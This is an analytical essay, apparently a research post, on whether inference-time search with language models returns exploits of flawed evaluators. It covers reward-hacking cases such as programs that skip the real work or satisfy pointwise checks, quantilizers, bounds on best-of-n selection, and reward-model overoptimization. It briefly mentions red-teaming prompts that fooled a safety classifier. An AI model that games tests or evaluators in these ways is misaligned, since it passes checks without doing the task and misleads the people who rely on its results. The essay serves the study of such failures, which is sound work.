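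A model can find an exploit that needs five coordinated changes in the same way. Random mutation would have to assemble it step by step and would usually need some reward along the way, as it did for Layzell's radio circuits. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on search for faster computer systems, reports that exploits became more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. In one case, a program had to balance work among the "experts", or subnetworks, of a large model. It achieved excellent balance by giving 97 percent of the experts no weight.

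However, longer reach also helps a search find intended solutions. The edits in the experiment with five bugs were correct repairs, which GenProg rarely produced. A proposer that understands code can write more sophisticated exploits but return fewer exploits overall, if correct programs have also become easier for it to write.

### What each argument needs

The argument from selection applies only to exploits that the proposer can reach, so the proposer's habits still matter. Dharna and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning case in which OpenAI researchers trained a network to imitate human Minecraft players and then rewarded it for obtaining items. Closing the inventory at the right moment made an item appear without the player crafting it. The item was useless but earned the reward, and the network learned the trick. Another version did not learn it. That version had been given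 extra practice on the first few minutes of human games, when players build proper tools, and the researchers suspect that its stronger habit of crafting properly kept it away from the trick. The scoring flaw was the same for both versions, so the flaw alone did not determine the outcome.

The exploit must also score at least as high as the intended solutions. With pass-or-fail tests it can only tie, so the chance that the search returns an exploit depends on how often the model writes exploits relative to correct programs. Suppose a model writes a correct program once in five attempts and an exploit once in a thousand. If the search picks at random among the programs that pass, it will return an exploit in about one in 200 successful runs, however large the budget. On a harder task, where the model writes a correct program only once in 10,000 attempts, about ten in eleven successful runs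 will return an exploit. The argument from selection is therefore strongest for tasks near the limit of the model's ability, which is also where people most want to use search.

The argument from knowledge applies only to flaws that a person could have thought of, but many flaws in evaluation code are of this kind. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in memory when space is short. One program was supposed to return the k most useful parts but returned all of them, and the evaluator never checked how many it received. A person could easily have foreseen this flaw. Random mutation could also have found it by removing the step that shortens the list, so the case fits both arguments equally well.

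### Where the predictions differ

The arguments from selection and from knowledge differ most clearly on flaws that nobody has described. Even the game's original developers did not know about the Q\*bert bug, so a model could hardly have read about it. The argument from selection predicts that search will find such flaws whenever its candidates happen to reach them. The argument from knowledge gives no reason to expect this.

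Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites prompts to provoke unsafe answers from another model, gives some support to the argument from selection. A learned classifier scored the answers. According to Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the project's researchers, the search drifted toward prompts so unlike ordinary text that the classifier mistook safe answers for unsafe ones. The search could find this weakness without anyone knowing about it. The team switched to a judge that compared answers with one another, which was less prone to the problem.

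The arguments also lead to different predictions for small budgets. With only one candidate there is no selection, so the optimizer's curse disappears. If the argument from knowledge is right, that one candidate can still be an exploit, and exploits should be more common when the model can read the evaluation code. Comparing single samples with the results of a long search, on the same task and with the same evaluator, would separate the two effects.

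Finally, if exploits come mostly from familiar ideas, people should be able to list many of them in advance. AlphaEvolve's developers tried this by writing known patterns into the instructions of a second model, which reviewed each experiment before it ran. Bäuerle and colleagues found that the reviewer caught common flaws effectively, but new exploits still often emerged during the search. They do not report how many of each there were. Some of the new exploits may have been ones a person could have thought of but didn't, which would still fit the argument from knowledge.

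## The view that a pretrained prior keeps search on intended solutions

A language model's knowledge of human writing is also a reason to expect fewer exploits. Most of what people write in response to a task is a sincere attempt at it, so a model trained on their writing should mostly propose sincere attempts, and a search can only return what the model proposes. On this view, the older exploits are weak evidence about language-model search because they came from proposers with no bias toward normal solutions.

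People who hold parts of this view mostly argued for them in other debates. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose's essay *AI is easy to control* puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who is much more pessimistic, answered it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Commenting on another reply, *quick takes on ai is easy to control*, Pope wrote that "Evolution analogies are bad". He was criticizing comparisons between AI training and the natural selection that produced humans, not judging the record of evolutionary algorithms. But the same caution applies to that record, because an old failure predicts a new one only if both have the same cause.

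Pope also comments that the essay's case depends on white-box optimization being better than black-box optimization at controlling a system. White-box optimization adjusts a model's weights directly, while black-box optimization works only from outputs and scores. Best-of-n and evolutionary program search are black-box methods, so Pope's reason for confidence applies to the training that produced the prior, but not to a search run afterward.

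### Strange exploits are improbable as text

A language model writes one token at a time. The probability of a whole text y, given a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A few unlikely tokens are therefore enough to make a text very improbable. Suppose an exploit needs ten particular tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand. A text containing all ten has a probability of at most 10⁻³⁰, so the chance of it appearing in 60,000 samples is less than one in 10²⁵.

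In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes uses invented numbers to illustrate how much pretraining concentrates probability. A model with random weights might write a correct answer to a hard proof question with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1 percent, training on human or AI feedback to 1 percent, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30 percent. In this example, pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷ and all later training by 300. Best-of-256 can multiply the chance of any output by at most 256. If pretraining leaves an exploit anywhere near 10⁻⁵⁰, sampling and selection will not find it.

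However, the chance of finding a flaw depends on the combined probability of all the texts that would trigger it. Any single long text is improbable, even a good one. A 200-token program whose tokens each have a probability of 70 percent has an overall probability of about 10⁻³¹, yet a model can easily write programs of that kind because so many variants would work. Search won't find an exploit that depends on one exact string of odd tokens, but it may find one that thousands of differently worded comments would trigger. The exaggerated code comments that fooled a language-model judge were probably of this second kind.

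This protection weakens when a search can build on partial successes, as many of the older searches did. Suppose an exploit requires four changes, and a language model makes each one once in a thousand attempts. The model would write all four together about once in a trillion attempts. If the evaluator rewards each change, and the search puts each improved program back into the prompt, the search needs only about 4,000 candidates on average. The improbability of strange text therefore protects best-of-n, which never builds on a candidate, much better than it protects evolutionary program search.

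### Natural solutions and intended solutions

A second reason for hope is that a model of human work generates what people would do if given the task. Byrnes develops this idea in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), using "ASI" for artificial superintelligence. Byrnes sees only two plausible ways an AI could accomplish something impressive. It could search for actions that achieve an objective, which Byrnes expects to be ruthless by default, or it could imitate skilled people, which is not ruthless by default because the people are not.

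In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes the abilities of current language models almost entirely to imitation. When a model's output forms part of a skillful plan, he argues, 99 percent of the explanation is that the output is "a thing that humans would output under similar circumstances". He thinks this helps explain why worrying about exploits became less common after ChatGPT appeared. People noticed that a language model asked to help make paperclips gives ordinary help instead of pursuing a literal-minded scheme.

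Anthropic's *persona selection model* is compatible with this view. In this account, a language model can be viewed as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI assistant behaves. If that character would not cheat on a task, 256 drafts should contain few attempts to cheat.

Byrnes notes that much training text is fiction or raw data, so it does not show how people behave. Models also do not always generalize as people would, as successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) show. Byrnes limits the claim about imitation to pretraining, and expects reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to favor success by any means. A commenter on the 2026 essay objects that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so evidence that abilities come mostly from pretraining may soon be out of date.

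Both of Byrnes's explanations also apply to inference-time search, where imitation produces the candidates and the search selects the one with the highest score. Good behavior in single samples is therefore not enough to predict what the search will return.

The larger difficulty is that people cheat too. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the example of a student who is rewarded for doing well on homework and copies another student's answers. Nothing about this is strange, and a good model of students would predict it. A solution is *natural* if people given the task would fairly often produce it. A natural solution need not be an intended one, and an intended one need not be natural:

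| | People often do this | People hardly ever do this |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended solution** | Writing a standard sorting function | Steering a two-wheeled robot to a light by spinning |
| **Exploit** | Copying another student's homework | Triggering the unknown scoring bug in Q\*bert |

A human-like prior makes everything in the right-hand column less likely, including the unusual solutions that would have been welcome. It distinguishes between the two entries on the left only by how often people do each. The programming equivalent of copying homework is looking up the answers that the tests expect and writing code that prints them. This is rare in published code, but any programmer could think of it.

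Selection can also change whom the model imitates, so the typical author of a single sample is a poor guide to the author of the best of many. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes prompting a model for the plan of a good and capable person. A single sample gives roughly what a random person of that description would write. Choosing the best of many samples favors less likely authors, such as a biologist having the best insight of a lifetime. In the worst case, the author could be a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. This possibility is speculative and matters only if the deceptive plan scores higher than the honest ones.

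### Mild selection from a trusted distribution

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed a way to get some of the benefit of optimization without going all the way to the highest score. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. A *quantilizer* starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. If D(a) is the original probability of an action a, its new probability, apart from ties at the cutoff, is:

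Q(a) = D(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and Q(a) = 0 otherwise

When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the trusted distribution, D. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over everything that has any probability under D. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a system told to cure cancer. A maximizer might reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other deadly disease. If that plan has a low probability under D, a quantilizer is less likely to choose it, however well it scores. With q at 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of sampling from D directly.

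A language model can supply the quantilizer's base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests drawing 1/q samples and returning the best, which is best-of-n sampling. Best-of-10 therefore behaves roughly like a quantilizer with q = 0.1. This is the most precise form of the hopeful view, because it implies that one of the most common kinds of inference-time search is already close to a design Taylor proposed for safety.

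Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three games in which the score given to the program differed from true performance:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward.
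- In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own, but true performance subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely.

Carey collected between 380 and 3,835 human plays of each game and trained neural networks to imitate either all of them or only the highest-scoring ones. Reinforcement learning programs trained directly on the score exploited it in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball program trapped the ball. The quantilizers had better true performance than these programs in every game.

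The quantilizers had more trouble outperforming plain imitation. In Hopper, imitating the top 1 percent of plays worked substantially better than imitating all of them, but milder selection made little difference. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantees applied only in Video Pinball, where the quantilizers approximated the ideal from a limited number of plays. The experiment supports staying close to human behavior but gives only weak support for adding selection on a flawed score.

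The protection also weakens as the budget grows. Best-of-256 corresponds to a q of about 0.4 percent, and best-of-60,000 to less than 0.002 percent. Evolutionary program search can use still more samples. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison in which FunSearch used millions of language-model samples and AlphaEvolve needed only thousands. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Tree search has a similar weakness because it selects at every step. Picking from the top tenth at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times more likely than it was under the model.

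Hard tasks create pressure to select strongly. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* illustrates this with an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, though not in the way a person would. When it imitates a person, it almost never succeeds, so a quantilizer based on the imitation must use a very small q. Suppose the imitation solves one puzzle in 10,000. A quantilizer with q at 1 percent would succeed only once in 100 attempts, since most of its top 1 percent would still be failures. Reliable success needs a q of about one in 10,000, which allows the expected cost to be up to 10,000 times that of the imitation. Mild selection is safest on tasks the model could nearly do without search.

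The original distribution must also be trustworthy. In a reply to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, one reader argues that unsafe behavior already in the training distribution is a bigger problem than the safety lost through selection. If a model already writes an exploit in one sample out of 20, best-of-10 is mild by Taylor's standard, but there is still about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the 10 samples contains an exploit.

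In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls mild optimization "load-bearing" for the good behavior of current models. Training on human feedback usually keeps optimization mild by penalizing movement far from the pretrained model. Byrnes warns that strong optimization against a learned reward model finds inputs that fool it. He imagines a critic replying that the resulting model just prints "bean bean bean" and becomes less capable, so the failure is harmless. That may be true of text that nobody acts on, but it is less reassuring when the output is a program, because the evaluator has to run it.

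### Short programs and simple answers

In the last argument, Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching over programs "might act as a powerful prior for simplicity and structure". Their example is the problem of connecting 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating any triangles or four-sided loops. An ordinary search adds and removes lines, and tends to get stuck on messy arrangements that no small change improves. AlphaEvolve instead searches over programs that draw the arrangement. The best answer, the Hoffman-Singleton graph, has a short description in code, which may not be true of the messy arrangements.

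A rough count shows how strong this preference could be. Fifty points have 1,225 possible connections, so there are 2¹²²⁵ possible arrangements. At eight bits per character, there are fewer than 2⁸⁰¹ programs of up to 100 characters, so they can produce fewer than one in 2⁴²⁴ of the arrangements. If only a few irregular arrangements can exploit a flaw in an evaluator, short programs will almost certainly not produce any of them.

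Georgiev and colleagues make this suggestion about finding good mathematics, and do not offer it as a defense against exploits. It would be a poor defense against simple exploits, because a preference for simplicity can favor them when the evaluator is crude. For example, the empty-list program is shorter than any program that sorts, and deleting a feature takes less code than repairing it.

They also report a "cheating phenomenon" in their own experiments, in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes, for example when the evaluator checked a condition only at separate points instead of over the whole function. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks only whole numbers. The short, readable function cos²(πx) − 0.5 passes because it equals 0.5 at every whole number, but it falls to −0.5 halfway between them.

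The preference for simplicity also disappears in AlphaEvolve's *search mode*, which Georgiev and colleagues used as standard when they wanted good constructions and did not need to understand how the program found them. Here the language model writes programs that search for an answer. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and is scored by the best object it finds, so one call to the language model can lead to millions of candidates. The model does not write those candidates itself, so neither its prior nor the length of the program is much of a guide to them. Blind search can therefore again reach a flaw that no person would think of and that no short program describes directly.

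One result shows that search mode is not confined to short, elegant answers. The problem is to find how low the peak of a function's convolution with itself can be, relative to the square of the function's total. A simple formula gives about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured to be the best possible value. Numerical searches later lowered this to 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032 with a highly irregular function. The improvement was genuine, so the irregularity was not a sign of cheating.

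The argument works better in what Georgiev and colleagues call *generalizer mode*, where a program must construct an answer for any problem size and the evaluator tests it on many sizes. A program that stored a separate irregular answer for each size would fail on new ones, so the score favors a general pattern. But if the evaluator had a flaw at every size, the score would still reward a short exploit.

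### A narrower claim

These arguments support a limited version of the view. A small search over a model's outputs will rarely return an exploit that requires text people would almost never write, provided that the model's later training has not made exploits more likely, the search scores complete outputs without feeding the winners back into the prompt, and the outputs do not run large searches of their own. This claim fits best-of-16 sampling on a task the model can often do much better than it fits a long AlphaEvolve run on an open problem. It also fits flaws that only one odd string can trigger better than it fits a test whose expected answers a program can print.

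The more samples a search draws, the rarer an exploit must be for the search to avoid returning it. If the exploit outscores every intended solution, best-of-256 has less than a 1 percent chance of returning it only when the model writes it less than about once in 25,600 samples. For best-of-60,000, the threshold is about once in six million. Search is less likely to return the exploit under pass-or-fail tests, because the exploit can only tie with correct programs, which may outnumber it.

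Reading a few dozen outputs cannot establish that an exploit is this rare. If a developer checks N independent samples and finds no exploits, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 25,600 would take about 77,000 samples with no exploits, 300 times as many as the search would draw. Someone would also have to check those samples without relying on the evaluator, because it would give an exploit a high score.

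## How far selection can move a model from its prior

Whether a pretrained prior protects a search from an exploit depends on how unlikely the exploit is under the model and how much the search can raise its probability. People rarely know how unlikely the exploit is, but for a simple method such as best-of-n, they can calculate in advance a limit on how much the search can raise its probability. More elaborate methods loosen that limit, and some remove it.

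### How many samples it takes to draw an exploit

Suppose a model writes an exploit with probability p each time it answers a prompt. A single sample avoids the exploit with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them is an exploit is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sample has probability p of containing the exploit, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so a search needs about 3/p samples for a 95 percent chance of drawing the exploit. If p is 10⁻⁴, that means 30,000 samples, half the number Gao and colleagues used in their largest runs. If the exploit needs twenty particular tokens, each with a probability of 10⁻³, p is 10⁻⁶⁰, and the search would take about 10⁴⁴ years at a billion samples per second.

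The value of p also differs between tasks, which an average can hide. A model with an average p of 10⁻⁴ might write the exploit once in 100 attempts on 1 percent of tasks and never on the rest. Best-of-256 would then draw the exploit on 92 percent of the vulnerable tasks, whereas using the average p for every task would give about 2.5 percent.

### The limit for best-of-n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive exactly how often best-of-n returns each output. Assume that no two outputs have the same score. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes output y, F(y) the probability that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y when all n samples score no higher than y but not all of them score lower, which has probability:

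π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

The right-hand side equals F(y) − F⁻(y), which is π(y), multiplied by a sum of n terms, none of them greater than 1. It follows that:

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) ≤ n · π(y)

Best-of-16 can return an output at most 16 times as often as the model produces it in a single sample, however flawed the evaluator is. The same limit applies to any group of outputs, such as all the exploits of a particular flaw.

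KL divergence measures the movement of the whole distribution. For a search that returns outputs with probabilities π⁽ⁿ⁾, it is:

D = Σ π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) · ln(π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) / π(y))

The KL divergence between a search's outputs and the model's prior is the average, over those outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the search made each one. If a search made every output it returned ten times more likely, the divergence would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

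Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression, which researchers had often treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound and that the true divergence can be much lower. If a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the evaluator prefers 1, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the search draws.

In another of their examples, a model has five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the other four are equally likely. After a few dozen samples, best-of-n nearly always returns the second-highest scorer, and the divergence settles near 1.4 nats. It stays there until n approaches 10,000, then rises toward 9.2 nats as the search starts to find the rare output. If that output is an exploit, a developer who tested budgets of 50, 100 and 200 samples would see results that appeared to have stopped changing.

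A language model normally gives every allowed string some probability above zero, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The model's "support", meaning the set of outputs with probability above zero, therefore normally includes every exploit that anyone could write down, even the one with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. People sometimes take reassurance from the fact that best-of-n can only return outputs within the support, but this doesn't rule out any of these exploits. The risk depends on whether an exploit is likely enough to turn up within the budget.

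The n-fold limit depends on capping the number of attempts at n. Many people who use language models for coding instead keep sampling until a program passes every test, which Beirami and colleagues call *rewind-and-repeat*. If a share w of the model's outputs pass, the loop takes 1/w samples on average and makes each passing output 1/w times as likely, so selection is stronger on harder tasks. Suppose a mistake in the tests prevents any correct program from passing, and one output in 50,000 exploits the tests. The loop will then take 50,000 samples on average and always return an exploit.

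### Selecting at every step

The limit is much looser for tree search, because it selects at every step. Keeping the best of n possible next steps can make a step up to n times more likely, so over T steps an output can become up to nᵀ times more likely. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most T times the best-of-n limit.

| Search | Samples drawn | Most it can multiply an output's probability | Upper limit on KL divergence |
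|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 16 | 1.8 nats |
| Best-of-320 | 320 | 320 | 4.8 nats |
| Best of 16 at each of 20 steps | 320 (single steps) | 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴ | 37 nats |

The last search writes about as much text as 16 complete outputs, so it is also much less expensive than best-of-320.

Whether selecting at each step makes an exploit more likely depends on how the exploit's early steps score. Suppose an exploit has 20 steps, and the model takes each step a quarter of the time once it has taken the previous ones. The model writes the whole exploit about once in a trillion attempts, and best-of-320 would return it at most about once in three billion runs. But if every step toward the exploit gets the top score, choosing the best of 16 at each step returns it in 82 percent of runs.

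If the evaluator scores the first ten steps the same as their alternatives and rewards only the last ten, the figure drops to about one run in a million. If an early step scores below its alternatives, the search keeps it only when all 16 samples contain it, which has a chance of about one in four billion. Stepwise selection therefore greatly favors exploits that score well from the beginning, and can select against those that score well only at the end.

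Process reward models are meant to score partial solutions well early on, but their scores are never exact. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) calculate how accurate the scores need to be. They study sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps many partial solutions, copies them in proportion to how much their scores have improved, and extends the copies. They measure error by comparing a partial solution's score with the average score of its possible next steps, which would be equal in a consistent scorer. If the two can differ by up to a factor of 1 + ε, the worst-case computation for any such method grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3), where T is the number of steps. With 20 steps, this factor is about 2 if ε is 5 percent and about 10,000 if ε is 100 percent. When ε is no larger than roughly 1/T, sequential Monte Carlo needs computation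 that grows only as T².

The theorem does not involve true quality, so a consistent scorer makes it easier to reach any output that the final evaluator rates highly, whether it is an intended solution or an exploit. But a consistent scorer rates a partial solution by the average result of completing it, so it gives little credit to the first steps of an exploit that the model would hardly ever finish. The larger danger in stepwise search is a process reward model that overrates the steps themselves. Snell and colleagues trained theirs toward consistency, but it still seems to have overrated repetitive, empty steps.

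### Putting winners back into the prompt

In evolutionary program search, the prompt changes after every round. Within a round, the n-fold limit still holds relative to what the model would write given that round's prompt, but not relative to what it would write given the original request. People use the original request when they sample a model to see how it behaves.

Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, analyze a simple case in which a language model is a mixture of authors, each with a different way of answering. When the prompt contains earlier answers, the model infers which author probably wrote them and continues like that author. The paper's search method adds an answer to the prompt only if its score passes a threshold, so the model increasingly imitates authors whose answers score well. Yu, Di and colleagues prove that this method can need fewer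 samples than best-of-n, and it also did better in their experiments.

The same mechanism can spread an exploit. Suppose one author in 1,000 tries to trick the tests and writes the exploit half the time, while the others write it once in a million attempts. Given the original request, the model writes the exploit about once in 2,000 attempts. Once one high-scoring copy enters the prompt, the model should infer that the author is almost certainly someone who tricks tests. It will then write the exploit about half the time, with no change to its weights and before any further selection.

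Yu and colleagues' model still limits how far selection can go. No prompt made of earlier answers can make an answer more likely than it is for the author most inclined to write it. If no author would write some exploit more than once in a billion attempts, putting winning answers back into the prompt cannot raise its chance of appearing in any single sample above one in a billion. This limit would preserve much of the prior's protection against very strange exploits.

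But the ceiling assumes that all the answers in a prompt are independent attempts by one author. Evolutionary program search breaks this assumption by asking the model to change the program it sees. A series of ordinary edits can then lead to a program that no author would have written from the original request, like the earlier exploit built from four separate changes. No fixed multiple of the original probability limits what such a search can return.

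Failed attempts can also guide a model. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) study a model that keeps its failed attempts in the prompt, criticizes each one and avoids the steps it identified as mistakes. They find that if the model can identify the first wrong step reasonably often, the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, the number of options at each step, and ln(1/γ), where γ is the lowest probability the model gives to a correct next step.

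The logarithm makes the prior much less important. A solution of 20 steps, each with a probability of 10⁻³, has the same total probability, 10⁻⁶⁰, as the twenty-token string that was hopeless for best-of-n. Suppose there are 1,000 options at each step, the criticism finds the first mistake half the time, and each criticism makes the bad step about a third as likely. Apart from constants and smaller factors, Wolf and colleagues' formula then gives about 300,000 attempts.

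A "correct" solution in this model is whatever ends the search, so the result can apply to exploits if a flawed evaluator decides when to stop. But the result requires very informative feedback. When a program fails a test, a language model may be able to trace the failure to an early mistake in solving the intended problem. It is much harder to identify the first step that led away from a bug nobody knows about. Wolf and colleagues also prove that if criticism identifies only mistakes in the second half of a solution until all of those are eliminated, even 2^(n/2) failed attempts may leave the chance of a correct first step unchanged, where n is now the number of steps. The result is therefore more worrying for exploits that the model can recognize and work toward than for ones it could only find by chance.

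### Programs that run their own search

All these limits apply to what the language model writes, but not to the candidates a program tries in its own search, as in AlphaEvolve's search mode.

Suppose a language model writes a program that generates ten million random objects and returns the one with the highest score. One object in a billion exploits a flaw in the evaluator and outscores everything else. A single program has about a 1 percent chance of finding such an object, and 256 programs have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. Counting only calls to the language model would give a search budget of 256, although the programs would have generated 2.56 billion objects.

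KL divergence does not measure the search that a program performs when it runs. If the model writes a single program exactly as it normally would, there has been no selection among programs, so the divergence is zero. The program may also be ordinary, since many programming courses teach random search and hill climbing (keeping any small change that raises the score). A strong human-like prior makes such programs more likely.

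The program must be able to calculate the score, or something close to it, while it runs. If it can submit only one final answer, its internal search may optimize something else and have no tendency to find flaws in the evaluator. Denying programs access to the scoring code would therefore remove much of the danger, but also much of the benefit. Where programs have access, it makes sense to measure the budget by the number of objects they score, including those that never reach the language model.

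### Small KL divergence and large harm

Developers often use KL divergence to judge how far they have pushed a model, on the assumption that an evaluator is reliable for outputs like those the model usually produces. Wahi tests this idea on a small example with five possible outputs and two flawed evaluators:

| Output | How often the model writes it | True quality | Score from evaluator A | Score from evaluator B |
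|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A single sample has an average true quality of 0.31. Evaluator A overrates two outputs, but they are rare, so a little selection helps. Average quality peaks at 0.68 with best-of-8, where the KL divergence is 1.1 nats. Quality then falls to 0.29 by best-of-100 and approaches 0.10 as the search gets closer to returning output e every time.

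Evaluator B overrates output a, which the model already writes most often. With two samples, average quality drops from 0.31 to 0.18, and with more samples it approaches zero. The KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, because output a can become at most twice as likely as before. Selection can therefore favor an exploit that is already common while hardly moving the model from its prior. With the other evaluator, a larger divergence of 1.1 nats more than doubled quality.

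KL divergence does put a limit on the damage, but a weak one. Let g be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates what the search returns, g₀ the same average for unselected samples, and M the difference between the evaluator's largest and smallest possible errors. Wahi gives this inequality, which follows from a standard result in information theory:

|g − g₀| ≤ M · √(D/2)

The left side cannot exceed M, so the inequality is useful only while D is below 2 nats. The best-of-n formula gives more than 2 nats from 20 samples on, so beyond that point the formula alone cannot rule out the worst possible change in the evaluator's error.

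If errors have no upper limit, they can be very large even when the divergence is close to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove this for heavy-tailed scores. Suppose the chance that an output scores above x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. A score above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion samples. If the model changes to produce such scores 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats. If it instead produces scores above 100,000 once in 10,000 samples, the average rises by a similar amount or more, with a divergence of about 0.002 nats. The average score can therefore grow without limit while the divergence shrinks toward zero. If the extreme scores come from errors, true quality need not improve at all.

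The theorem shows that such a model exists, and training with a KL penalty could in principle move toward it. Best-of-n couldn't produce it with any realistic number of samples. The first version makes a group of outputs ten million times more likely, which, under the n-fold limit, would take at least ten million samples. That limit is therefore a much stronger protection than a small KL divergence.

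Heavy-tailed errors can still make best-of-n useless, as described earlier, and light-tailed errors can too if their size depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an evaluator that is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for those within one standard deviation of average quality. The noise follows a bell curve centered on zero. If its standard deviation is twice that of quality, extreme scores nearly always belong to these middling outputs, so stronger selection eventually stops finding the best ones.

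### Coverage and the right number of samples

If too many samples are harmful and too few miss good answers, there should be a best number in between. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate it from two properties of the task. The first is ε, the evaluator's typical error on the model's own outputs (the square root of the average squared error). The second is *coverage*, which measures how often the model produces the answers that an ideal search would return. If π* is the distribution of those ideal answers, the coverage coefficient is:

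C = average of π*(y)/π(y), over answers y drawn from π*

A high coefficient means poor coverage. If there is one ideal answer and the model writes it once in 10,000 attempts, C is 10,000.

Huang and colleagues prove that, once N is large enough for the coverage, the average shortfall of best-of-N compared with the ideal is at most a constant times:

R · C · ln(R/ε)/N + √(N · ε²)

Here R is the highest possible quality. The first term shrinks as N grows, because the search becomes more likely to draw a good answer. The second term grows as the square root of N, because the search also becomes more likely to draw an answer that the evaluator overrates. The square root comes from the N-fold limit. Selection can make each output up to N times more likely, so it can raise the average squared error by a factor of up to N, and the root-mean-square error by up to the square root of N. The two terms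 balance when N is roughly (R · C/ε)^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor.

A small average error can therefore be misleading. Suppose an evaluator is exact except on one output in 256, which it overrates by half the scale. Its typical error is only about 3 percent of the scale, but the formula's second term for best-of-256 is half the scale. Best-of-256 will draw at least one overrated output in 63 percent of runs, and will return one if they score highest. The same evaluator does no harm if the overrated outputs are so poor that they still score below good answers. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow as √N for some tasks, so a tighter analysis cannot remove the second term in general.

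A better search method can't remove all the risk either. They show that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the model and scores the results loses at least a quarter of √(C · ε²). If the model writes the ideal answer once in 10,000 attempts (C = 10,000) and the evaluator's typical error is 1 percent (ε = 0.01), the minimum loss is a quarter of the scale. Search therefore needs an especially accurate evaluator on hard tasks, where the model rarely writes the ideal answer.

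Best-of-N has the further disadvantage that a single number controls both how widely it searches and how strongly it selects. Huang and colleagues propose a method called *InferenceTimePessimism* that separates the two. It draws N samples and gives each a weight:

w(y) = max(0, (score(y) − λ)/β)

The threshold λ makes the average weight equal to 1, and β is a caution setting chosen in advance. The method then draws fresh samples one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. An output can become at most about R/β times likelier, whatever N is. If β is a tenth of R, the limit is about ten times, even with a million samples. This resembles a quantilizer, which also caps how much likelier any action can become.

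With the right β, InferenceTimePessimism matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor, and extra samples never push it below that guarantee. In experiments on school mathematics problems, best-of-N lost accuracy at large N, while InferenceTimePessimism did not. The right β depends on coverage and the evaluator's error, and developers usually can't measure either exactly. As with quantilizers, a cautious setting also gives up much of the benefit on hard tasks.

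## Whether learned graders misjudge fluent text

A language model's prior protects a small search from a flawed grader only if the grader's mistakes are confined to text the model rarely writes, such as gibberish. If a reward model also overrates ordinary answers, best-of-n can find them within a few hundred samples. Researchers test this by having a learned grader choose among ordinary samples from a model, then checking its choices against known answers. Learned graders misjudge these samples often enough to make search worse, but few experiments show a trick like GenProg's empty list.

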